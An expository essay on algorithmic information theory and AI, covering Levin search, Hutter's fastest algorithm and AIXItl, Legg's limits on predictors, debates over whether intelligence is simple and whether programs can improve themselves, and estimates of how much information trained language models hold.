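Given enough time, a program that fits on a page can match any other problem solver on a very wide range of problems. This is the best argument against the view that high performance requires a long program, and it doesn't depend on an unusual reference machine. The main examples are Levin search, a later algorithm by Marcus Hutter for precisely defined problems, and AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. All three search through enormous numbers of programs, and each has a way to recognise a good one.

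### Levin search

Some problems are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but multiplying two proposed factors takes almost none. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a single method for all such problems. It runs every possible program, checks each answer that comes out, and stops at the first correct one.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, each program p of fewer than i bits runs for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, where l(p) is its length, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Because the weights 2^(−l(p)) of prefix programs sum to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

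Suppose a 20-bit program would solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. In phase 30 it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps, which is enough. All the phases up to and including this one together take fewer than 2^31 steps, or about two billion, which an ordinary computer can run in a few seconds. In general, if program p solves the problem in T steps, Levin search takes 2^l(p) × T steps, to within a small factor.

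Levin search does not require knowing p in advance. The factor 2^l(p) is the same for every instance of the problem, so Levin search is slower than the best program by at most a fixed factor, however large the numbers to be factorised. It is also within a fixed factor of any cleverer search method, since that method is itself a program. Hutter uses this fact to assess a cruder schedule, which gives the first program every second step, the second program every second step of those that remain, and so on. This schedule is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, because Levin search is one of the programs it runs.

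Levin search doesn't need stored information about which programs halt, because it ends when a correct answer passes the check, whatever the other programs would have done later. A predictor can't check its guess this way, because it must guess before the next digit arrives.

### The price of each extra bit

The fixed factor can be very large. If the shortest fast solver were 100 bits long instead of 20, the same calculation would give up to 2^111 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 80 million years to perform that many.

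Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of algorithmic information theory, found this kind of optimality too abstract. Levin agrees that the constant is the difficulty, since each wasted bit in a program doubles the search time, but he doubts that it has to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove theorems and design nuclear weapons, so they must have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing. He poses this as an open problem about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. He asks whether there is an algorithm for this task such that no other runs ten times faster on any infinite set of networks.

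Levin calls his view of the brain "just a feeling", and the human example doesn't show that a good guesser has a short description. A programming language in which useful programs are short greatly reduces the search needed to find them, but the language may take many bits to describe.

A solver can also acquire such a language from experience. Ray Solomonoff observed that past problems let us encode new solutions more briefly, for example by reusing parts of old ones. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this idea for language models. In its main theorem, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits can make the search about a billion times faster. On tasks with a checker, learning therefore saves time but doesn't change what a solver can eventually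 achieve. Achille and Soatto warn that a large model with no penalty for time could become a "savant" that solves problems by brute force without learning anything that transfers. They acknowledge that the setting is narrow, because most real problems also require learning what counts as success.

Practical descendants of Levin search rely on this kind of guidance. *The New AI* describes a version that adjusts the probabilities of programs after each solved problem. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) builds on a method that guides the search with a user-supplied policy. That method has a guaranteed limit on the number of steps, which depends on how good the policy is.

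### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes as long as finding one. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is an example. Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids the check by looking for proofs. The user supplies any program p\* that solves the problem, however slowly, or an exact specification of the solution. The algorithm then runs three processes side by side:

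- Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules, and looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p\* and takes no longer than some time bound t. It adds each such pair to a list.
- Process B also gets 10%. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
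- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current best program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B finds a better one, and prints the answer as soon as a program finishes.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its repeated restarts can use up to four times the time bound, and since C gets only four fifths of the computer's time, the total can reach five times the bound.

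The standard method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method exists that takes a number proportional to n² log n. If one does, and its correctness and time bound can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already runs within a factor of 5 of that bound on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

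"Large enough" is a severe condition because the constant c grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. A proof of only 1,000 bits makes c more than 10^300 steps. *The New AI* notes that an additive constant is generally preferable to Levin's multiplicative one, but that either can make a search infeasible.

Hutter also shows that the program whose running time grows most slowly can be nearly the shortest. If the shortest program that provably solves the problem is supplied to the algorithm as p\*, the combination is longer by only a fixed number of instructions and has the same guarantee of speed. A longer program can therefore save at most a fixed amount of computation, apart from the factor of 5. This does not contradict Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have an endless series of ever faster and longer programs and no fastest one, because Hutter's algorithm ignores any program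 without a proof of correctness.

### AIXItl

Hutter's fastest algorithm needs an exact statement of the problem. Hutter points out that unlimited computation makes optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. AIXI is his proposed definition, and AIXItl is a version that a computer could in principle run.

Checking a policy is also harder than checking a factorisation. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which adapts Levin search to policies, notes that the original method assumes a fast way to verify solutions, and that in a task with random elements the same program can take a different number of steps on each run. AIXItl instead requires every candidate program to output an action and an estimate of its future reward at each cycle of action and observation. A candidate is eligible only if there is a proof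 that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments.

Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of a fixed length, keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind, and collects the programs they are about, discarding any longer than l bits. Then, in every cycle, it runs each remaining program on the history so far for at most t steps. A program that runs out of time is given a claimed value of zero. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest claimed value, then reads the next observation and reward.

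The table gives an example with small settings:

| Setting | What it limits | Example | Bits needed to write the number | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | Length of each candidate | 100 bits | 7 | Up to about 2^100 candidates per cycle |
| t | Steps per candidate per cycle | 10^9 | 30 | Multiplies the cost of each cycle |
| Proof length | Length of each string tested as a proof | 1,000 bits | 10 | About 10^307 steps before the first action |

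Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, or about 10^39 here. At 10^18 steps per second, each action would take about 40 trillion years. The program consists of fixed instructions and the three numbers, which take 47 bits plus markers to show where each number ends. Raising l from 100 to one million would make the program about 13 bits longer.

Hutter proves that AIXItl, a short program, always claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits on length, time and proof. If some program outperforms human intelligence, then on Hutter's account AIXItl with suitable settings will too, but it will take longer by an extremely large constant factor.

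However, the theorem ranks agents by what they can prove about themselves, so it doesn't apply to a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate of its reward in the time available. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever made without some process of justification, but allows that this process may not yield a provable estimate of reward. The winning candidate can also change from one cycle to the next, and a chess program that takes over mid-game may be unable to continue its predecessor's plan. Some programs that never overestimate their reward may also have no proof of this, or only a very long one.

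### The shortest program for a given amount of computation

While writing a paper on how simple or complicated intelligence is, Anna Salamon asked in an online discussion how program length depends on computing power. She defined k(x, y) as the length of the shortest program that reaches an intelligence of at least x, on Legg's measure, within y steps of computation. She expected k(x, y) to become quite small as y grows, for any x that a computable agent can reach, and she wanted an actual number.

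One reply cited Legg's theorem as proof that great intelligence must be complex. Others estimated that AIXItl would fit on one page, or in about 300 lines plus whatever the machine needs for ordinary mathematical operations. At 40 characters per line, 300 lines take up about 96,000 bits uncompressed.

Salamon's expectation is correct for the score Υ, at least in Leike and Hutter's setting, where the short search program, which stores a few digits of AIXI's score, comes close to the maximum. AIXItl supports her claim less than the replies suggest, because Hutter's theorem compares claimed rewards and gives no figure for Υ.

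The search may have to reach a very large y before k(x, y) becomes small, and no computable function of the number of stored digits can bound the time this takes. If such a bound existed, a program could run the search for that long and calculate AIXI's score to any accuracy. But no program can calculate the score, because some environments in this setting run a given program and give a reward only if it halts, so the score encodes information about which programs halt.

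### What MC-AIXI can generalise

Somebody in the discussion also reported that MC-AIXI, the agent that came first in Legg and Veness's test, compiled to 3 megabytes, or about 24 million bits, nearly all of it mathematical libraries. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a practical agent that replaces both parts of AIXI's one-line definition. The agent samples some possible futures at random and explores the promising ones further, rather than examining every future, which would take time exponential in the number of steps ahead. It also replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple models that predict each bit from a limited number of the bits just before it.

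Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture predicts well if it contains a good model of the environment. For instance, if one model is exactly right and has an initial weight of 2^−20, the total expected squared error is at most about 14. So if the mixture keeps predicting badly, it contains no good model, and more computation won't help unless it adds better models.

A participant who had tried MC-AIXI wrote that it worked only on toy problems, and that a century of growth in computing power would not enable it to distinguish two faces in image files. Joel Veness replied that so much computing power would improve the agent significantly, but he agreed about the images. He explained that the mixture never comes near the full power of Solomonoff's method, and that with a reasonable amount of data it can exploit only very simple structure. Without such structure, it does little better than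 rote learning. He expected progress to be gradual, and the next version to have about three times as many lines of code.

MC-AIXI therefore doesn't show that a short program can be highly capable with a practical amount of computation. Its short definition comes from AIXI, but the approximation loses most of the generality that made AIXI interesting. MC-AIXI doesn't show that this is impossible either, since a different short program might generalise much better.

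### Why Legg's lower bound still applies

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) write in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that 100 lines of Python are easily enough for a learning algorithm that, with "literally infinite computing power", can match every computable predictor in the long run. This is compatible with Legg's theorem, which covers only predictors that halt. The 100 lines do not define such a predictor, because they rely on infinite computing power to get the final value of a calculation that never ends.

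Adding a rule that fixes the number of steps for each guess turns the 100-line program into an ordinary predictor, so the lower bound applies. If Salamon had measured intelligence by the level n that a predictor covers, her function k(x, y) would instead have been at least n − c, however large the amount of computation y.

AIXItl has the same limit as other computable policies. With the settings in the table, it earns nothing in its diagonal environment, whose description is barely longer than AIXItl's own. A short program could earn the full reward there by running AIXItl and taking a different action. But that program would need more than t × 2^l steps per cycle, far more than the t allowed, so it isn't among the candidates AIXItl has to match.

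Larger settings allow AIXItl to include this program, but the new AIXItl has its own, slower diagonal environment. The earlier bound on policies that cover level n implies that an AIXItl covering that level would need settings that together take about n bits to describe, apart from a constant. A number such as 2^(2^1000) is huge but easy to describe, so it would not be enough for a high level.

### Legg's theorem on unprovable predictors

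Legg's 2006 paper also shows a limit on what mathematicians can prove about predictors (Theorem 7.1). Predictors that cover level n exist for every n. But for any consistent formal system that can express such statements, there is a number m such that, for every level n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor covers level n.

The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Given n, let s be a program that goes through the system's proofs one by one until it finds a proof of a statement of the form "p covers level n", then prints p and halts. It contains a description of the formal system, instructions for listing proofs, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits.

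Suppose s finds a proof. Running s and then the predictor p that it prints is one way to compute p's guesses, so K(p) is no greater than the length of s, plus a constant. But if p really covers level n, its complexity is at least n − c. Together these give

n − c ≤ K(p) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + C,

where C includes the description of the formal system. For large n the left side is greater than the right, which is impossible. So s never finds a proof, because there isn't one.

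If c and C add up to 1,000 bits, the contradiction appears once n exceeds about 1,017, so m is only slightly larger than c + C. Legg puts m on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. He gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible because the axioms and rules for most of mathematics are short.

The argument assumes that everything the system proves is true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Consistency is enough if the system can also prove the lower bound on predictors. In that case, a proof that p covers level n would lead to a proof that p has no short description. The system could also verify that the short program s prints p, so it would be inconsistent.

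The theorem also allows a proof in a stronger system. Suppose we add a true axiom that gives the value of h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The new system can then prove that the predictor storing h covers level n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the axiom lengthens the system's description by about n bits and raises m accordingly. Without the axiom, we know that one of the roughly 2^(n+1) possible values of h gives a predictor that covers level n, but we can't prove which one.

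### Whether powerful algorithms must come from experiment

Because very general predictors are complex, Legg expects their theory to be so hard to work with that developing these predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He also concludes from Theorem 7.1 that no one can discover extremely powerful learning algorithms mathematically.

The inference from high complexity to difficult theory is doubtful, because a long program can still be easy to analyse. The predictor that stores h takes about n bits to describe, but nearly all of them are the digits of one number. The rest is a few lines of code, and the proof that it works, given the right h, takes a paragraph.

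If nobody can prove that a predictor covers level 2,000, experiments can't confirm it either. A billion correct guesses don't show that the next one will be correct, and no finite number of tests can show that a program halts on every string.

An agent can be useful without such a proof. The theorem concerns only one property, and mathematicians can prove many others. Legg's Lemma 6.2 constructs a predictor of fixed length and proves that it learns every sequence that some program can compute within a time limit. The error bound of Veness and colleagues holds for any mixture of the kind they describe. An engineer may also be satisfied with a system that performs well on its intended tasks, even if no theorem guarantees that it will. Legg may well be right that capable systems come mostly from experiment, but not because of Theorem 7.1.

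Hutter's fastest algorithm is correct, but its correctness cannot be proved within the formal system it searches. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with observing that such a proof would establish the system's consistency from within, which Gödel showed to be impossible. People can still use the algorithm and trust it as much as they trust the axioms.

### The dispute over a simple theory of intelligence

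Researchers disagreed about whether intelligence is simple long before they had these theorems. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, suggested that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the large engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. In the opposing view, which Salamon and colleagues attribute to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the human mind is like a Swiss army knife, a collection of special solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, with no simple theory behind it.

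Salamon and colleagues use the term "intelligibility of intelligence" for the extent to which efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. Their question differs from Legg's because it is about efficient algorithms. In terms of k(x, y), they ask how short a program can be when y is a feasible amount of computation. Neither Legg's lower bound nor the short search programs settle this, and Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms requiring infinite computing power don't show whether practical ones exist.

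They argue that several forecasts depend on the answer. If intelligence is highly intelligible, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. AI systems would then have a large advantage over people in designing better AI, so progress beyond the human level could be sudden. People might also understand the designs well enough to prove them safe. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, progress should be gradual, and the resulting systems would be opaque and too complicated to prove safe.

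Their evidence is mixed:

- Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. If adding more of the same structure helps, evolution need not invent a new trick for each improvement. By comparison, no simple edit to the first half of a telephone directory will produce the second half.
- Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to reach from a simple nervous system. The nervous system itself may have been an extremely unlikely development.
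- People are far better at seeing and finding their way than at long mental arithmetic. They seem to apply specialised abilities to new tasks by analogy, so a collection of specific skills may be able to imitate general intelligence.
- Human culture has gained from general methods such as science and markets, and also from particular inventions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. AI research shows the same mixture, with general tools for reasoning about probability on one side and Google's method of ranking web pages on the other.

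Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility and a relatively abrupt rise in AI capability. Even this may be slightly too strong, because the correlation with brain size suggests that enlarging a brain takes few extra instructions but is little evidence of how many the basic design needs. They also note that no learning algorithm is best in all possible worlds, so a general method can work only if the world has regularities that many tasks share. Much of a short general learner's success would then come from those regularities.

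The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published that paper, still holds that intelligence is understandable, but its reasons for asking the question have changed. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for the MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, connects the question with whether people could ever build a superintelligence safely. It gives four reasons for expecting that science can explain intelligence. First, claims that something is beyond explanation have usually failed, as vitalism did in biology. Second, human brains that evolved for making handaxes also produced nuclear reactors, so the two must share some common pattern. Third, human behaviour has regularities that nobody has yet explained, such as the amnesiac patient who repeats the same joke. Fourth, researchers already understand some principles, including Solomonoff's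 prior as an account of what makes a hypothesis simple.

The handaxe argument is the most persuasive of these, because a separate trick for every task could not have prepared anyone to build a reactor. But reactors also required centuries of accumulated knowledge, so the argument supports the claim that the ability to learn is compact more strongly than the claim that an educated adult has a compact description. Solomonoff's prior defines simplicity precisely, but no program can compute it, so it helps little with efficiency.

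Present AI systems don't fit neatly on either side. According to the same page, the field has recently advanced by finding ways to "grow" systems, without a deeper understanding of intelligence. The 2010 forecasts grouped opaque systems with collections of special tricks and did not consider a general training method that produces an opaque result. If Anyone Builds It's *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* answers its title question with "Probably" and mentions that researchers have worked out how a small neural network does addition. It adds that nobody knows exactly why language models make the chess moves they do.

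*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* concedes that a language model such as ChatGPT may have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places in the network. It compares this to a burning log, where we may never predict which ember will float off first but still understand what fire is. The comparison is fair for a theory of intelligence in general, but K(π) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces all of a policy's behaviour, and that program must encode every such detail that affects what the system does.

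## Where an agent's information comes from, and how much a trained network holds

The details of a trained network's behaviour come mostly from its training, and an inequality limits how much information each part of that training can supply. The inequality also helps settle whether a program can improve itself and gives one of two upper bounds on the complexity of a trained network.

### An accounting rule for learning

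Suppose an agent starts as a program A₀, reads data D, uses random bits R and runs for T steps. We then copy its state and release the copy, A_T, as a new agent with an empty history. One way to describe A_T is to give the shortest programs for A₀, D, R and T, followed by fixed instructions to run A₀ on D and R for T steps and use the resulting state as the new agent. Therefore

K(A_T) ≤ K(A₀) + K(D) + K(R) + K(T) + c,

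where c is the length of the instructions.

The relevant size of the data is their description complexity, not their raw length, so a thousand copies of a book add little more than one copy. The agent's own actions don't need to be recorded, because the program can recompute them. If the environment is a program, such as a chess simulator, its code can replace the record of its responses.

Each toss of a real coin normally adds about one bit of information. But most software takes its "random" numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates them from a short seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator in JAX, a machine-learning library. This generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. A 64-bit seed can produce billions of digits, but they add only the information in the seed and a fixed amount for the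 generator. Large training runs can also pick up real randomness by accident, for example when processors add numbers in an order that varies with their timing, which changes the rounding errors. Reconstructing such a run exactly would require a record of that order.

The rule would be false without the stopping time. A program of a few lines can count upwards in binary forever, and the code of every possible AI system appears in its memory at some point. To pick out a particular million-bit string, we have to stop the count at the right one of about 2^1,000,000 numbers, and specifying which one takes about a million bits. On a real computer the stopping time adds very little, since any number of steps up to 10^60 can be specified in about 215 bits.

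An agent that receives no data and no random bits can therefore gain only the few bits that specify when it stops. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simulated evolution of 10^44 organisms that prints the winner after a set number of generations. The winner may look intricate, but its description complexity is no greater than that of the program that defines the simulation. He also points out that a part can be more complex than the whole. If the laws of physics took 500 bits to write down, a program of about that length could produce the universe, but describing the Earth alone would also require saying where in the universe it is.

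### What computation adds when time is limited

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. Its trained network takes up megabytes, but by the rule above, the network's description complexity may be far smaller, because a program containing the rules of chess, the training method, a seed and the number of games could regenerate it. Finzi and colleagues object that AlphaZero clearly learned something, and that a theory in which this amounts to almost no information leaves out the computation required.

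Epiplexity is a proposed measure of how much structure an observer with limited time can extract from data. Among all programs that run within the time limit, one minimises the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The expected number of bits measures how much of the data looks random to that observer.

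They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Language models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. Eight bits can specify any of the 256 rules of this kind, so the three cases hardly differ in description complexity.

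The amount of structure depends on the observer's time limit, whereas K allows unlimited time. AlphaZero's K can therefore be small even though nobody could play well from the short description without repeating the training.

### Does description complexity limit self-improvement?

One argument against self-improving AI has two premises: a more intelligent program must be more complex, and no program can output one more complex than itself. If both were true, no program could write a more intelligent successor.

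The second premise is nearly correct for a program that receives no outside data or randomness. If such a program runs for 10^30 steps, the complexity of its successor can exceed its own by about 113 bits plus a constant. But the first premise is false. A table of ten thousand past positions of a planet takes more bits than a formula for the planet's orbit, and it predicts future positions less accurately.

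A more careful version of the argument assumes that the starting program is the shortest one that reaches its level of performance. Any better program is then at least as long, and if it is longer by more than a constant, the starting program cannot produce it. This is valid, but a program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest possible. The assumption also leaves out the effect of time. Given unlimited time, a program that writes a better successor and hands control to it is already as good as the successor, but people who discuss self-improvement usually care about what a system can do in the near term.

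AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10^20 games have almost the same description, because only the number of games differs, but the second plays far better as soon as we switch it on. A program can improve itself in the same sense by drawing more conclusions from the information it already has, or by rewriting its code to run faster. This is the best reply to the argument because it is consistent with all of the theory about K.

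Extra memory is a weaker reply. It adds almost nothing to K, but it can let a program finish calculations it previously had to abandon.

Outside data remove the limit on K, because K(D) can grow as long as the agent keeps observing. Data are also sometimes indispensable, since no amount of reasoning or self-improvement can reveal how a coin tossed out of sight landed. The argument is right to that extent, but it applies only to a system that never observes the world.

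Another reply uses a search program that gives every candidate program an intelligence test with a fixed time limit and outputs the best one. The complexity of that output is at most the complexity of the search program, including its test and time limit, plus a constant. So if a short test can identify a highly capable program, such a program need not be complex, and people could easily have started with a longer one. The test might have to be very long, though, if it also had to establish whether a candidate respected human values.

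By Legg's lower bound, a closed program of ten million bits still cannot turn itself into a predictor that covers a level much above ten million, and it would probably start far below that limit. Yudkowsky discusses a similar limit on solving the halting problem, and writes that he would be astonished by a Turing machine with 500 states that solved it for every machine with up to 50 states.

Data could raise this limit only if they contained the right halting information. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes to show which programs halt. An agent could not check that a program runs forever, so it could use the light only if its designers had built it to trust the flashes. In a universe with computable laws, no such light would stay accurate.

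### The genome and the adult brain

The accounting rule separates a learner from the trained agent it becomes. For a person, the learner is roughly what the genome specifies, and the trained agent is the adult. One copy of the human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so storing it takes at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Common estimates put the adult brain at around 10^14 connections between nearly 10^11 nerve cells. Naming the cell at the far end of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a plain list would need nearly 4 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome. The genome therefore cannot contain such a list. Some of the wiring may follow from compact rules of growth, which would make its description complexity much lower than the length of the list. The rest must come from experience or from chance events during development, and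 comparing the size of the list with that of the genome doesn't reveal how much each contributes. If the senses delivered a million bits per second, an invented figure, they would supply about 8 × 10^14 bits in 25 years, although much of this would be repetitive or leave no trace.

The size of the genome is only an upper bound on the innate design it encodes, because many of its letters may have no effect on the brain. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, cites estimates of 200 to 800 million bits for the useful information in the whole genome, and adds that the smallest algorithm with human learning ability could have a very different size. The bound also assumes a living cell that can read DNA, much as K assumes a reference machine, so a full description of a newborn would have to include the egg cell and the conditions in the womb.

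Raj hypothesizes that an agent's starting size limits what it can learn efficiently. He supposes that an agent needs certain information about its environment from the start, and can acquire any that is missing only by slow trial and error, as evolution does. In his example, an agent needs 400 million bits to learn what a person learns in 25 years. If evolution finds these bits 30 at a time, with a billion agents alive at once, finding them all takes about 170 million years. He concludes that AI systems could not quickly build a series of ever more powerful successors.

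Raj doesn't prove his hypothesis, and the accounting rule doesn't support it, because the rule limits the amount of information, not the speed of learning. His estimate is also extremely sensitive to the figure of 30 bits at a time. By his formula, finding the bits would take about 250,000 years at 20 at a time and about 130 billion years at 40.

### Two upper bounds on a trained network

There are two obvious ways to describe a trained network. We can list its weights, compressed as far as possible, and add the code that runs it. Or we can give the training code, the data and the random seed, and repeat the training. The network's complexity is at most the length of the shorter description, up to an additive constant.

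Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify each one. The code for training or running such a model is negligible in size compared with the parameters and training data. The last row of the table assumes that a good compressor needs 3 bits per token.

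| Contents of the description | Bits for each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 15 trillion tokens, listed in full | 17 | 2.6 × 10^14 |
| 15 trillion tokens, compressed | 3 | 4.5 × 10^13 |

Even when compressed, the training data take about 350 times as many bits as the weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of this model's training data as about 7 terabytes. That seems too small for uncompressed text, since it is less than half a byte per token, but even 7 terabytes would be more than 400 times the size of the weights.

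Mistral Large 4, a much larger model, has 1.05 trillion parameters. Assuming 16 bits each, that is about 1.7 × 10^13 bits, or 2.1 terabytes. If the model was trained on more than about a trillion tokens, a plain list of that data at 17 bits per token would be longer than the parameters. AlphaZero's training description is probably shorter than its parameters, because it contains the rules of a game instead of a large collection of text.

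Neither figure is a lower bound, since a shorter program might produce the same behaviour. Some savings are certain. For instance, a layer with 10,000 interchangeable units computes the same function with its units listed in any order, so fixing the order by a rule saves up to about 118,000 bits. Nobody knows how much more could be saved. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that a given formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above some limit, and Finzi and colleagues report that on typical machines this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. We can therefore never expect a proof that a model whose weights take 10^11 bits has a complexity anywhere near that.

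### How many bits a parameter can store

Researchers can measure how much information a network can hold if they know exactly how much they gave it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists, and a place of work determined by the employer. I estimate from the lengths of those lists that a biography contains about 48 bits of information apart from the name, however many words it uses.

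 They varied the wording and order of the sentences, so the models had to store the facts and not a fixed text.

After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly four million people. With only 100 exposures, the models stored 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, they stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token raised this to about half.

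Morris and colleagues trained small models on data with no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training data. As the dataset grew, the savings rose and then levelled off at about 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers the average was 3.83, so doubling the size of each parameter added only 9% to what it could store.

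Later measurements vary more widely:

- *Random labels.* *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 96 training runs on random labels, with a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter.
- *Adapters.* *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) covers small sets of parameters that engineers add to an existing model. The adapter for one model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This may be too low, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading and training stopped after 16,000 steps.

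Capacity therefore depends on the task and the training as well as the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, aims to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they can recall. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a tenfold difference in how often each fact appeared in training could change such an estimate by a factor of two, unless the method corrects for it.

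Storing random data also gives a kind of lower bound on K. Suppose a network saves M bits in encoding a truly random dataset. If the network's description were much shorter than M bits, the network and the encoded data together would describe the dataset in far fewer bits than it contains, which is possible for hardly any random dataset. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of results has 6.86 million parameters and, in 16-bit form, stored about 25 million bits. If the data were truly random, the model's complexity would almost certainly be between about 25 million bits and the 110 million bits of its weights. If the data came from a pseudorandom generator, however, a short program could regenerate them and repeat the training, so the lower bound would fail.

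The bound doesn't apply to a model trained on ordinary text either. Capacity is the most a network can hold, and a particular network may hold much less.

### Compressing the weights

Quantisation stores each trained parameter with fewer bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods reach 4 bits per parameter or fewer with only a minor loss of performance. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3 8B would shrink from 1.3 × 10^11 to 3.2 × 10^10 bits. The quantised network is a slightly different policy, so the smaller figure is not an upper bound on the complexity of the original. It is more relevant to how long a description must be to achieve a given level of performance.

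Allen-Zhu and Li found a much larger loss. Quantising their models to 8 bits per parameter did no harm, but quantising them to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Their models were full of unrelated facts and had little spare capacity, while ordinary models usually store less than they could. The quantisation method also matters, and Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one.

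Pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and Qiu and colleagues cite many studies in which a small fraction of the parameters was enough. But pruning and quantisation both start from the final weights, so they can miss a short description of the network. If a network starts with a billion random weights generated from a known seed and is trained on only a few examples, the seed, the examples and the training code describe it almost completely. Yet its final weights look neither sparse nor repetitive, and quantisation would still need at least a billion bits to store them.

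### Describing a network through its training

Prequential coding avoids this problem by using the network to encode its training data as it learns. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their networks stay identical, and they repeat the process with the next batch. A batch to which the network gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so later batches take fewer bits as the predictions improve. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier brought this approach to deep learning in their 2018 paper "The Description Length of Deep Learning Models".

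The total length is a valid upper bound on the network's complexity, but it includes every unpredictable detail of the data. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits the finished network would need to encode the same data. For example, if a thousand tokens took 5,000 bits during training and the finished network would need 3,000, the estimate for the network is 2,000. Finzi and colleagues warn that this is not a true bound. Both numbers may exceed the shortest possible code length, and if the 3,000 has more excess than the 5,000, the estimate is too low.

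Qiu and colleagues' requential coding gives a valid description of a trained network, called the student, without encoding the original data. The student uses a known seed to generate numbered candidate batches of training data from its own predictions. A second network, the teacher, normally learns from real data at the same time. At each step, a selection rule picks one candidate so that the selected batches follow the teacher's probabilities, and the student trains on it. The description records only the number of each selected batch. Anyone with these numbers can regenerate the batches and repeat the student's training without the teacher or the real data.

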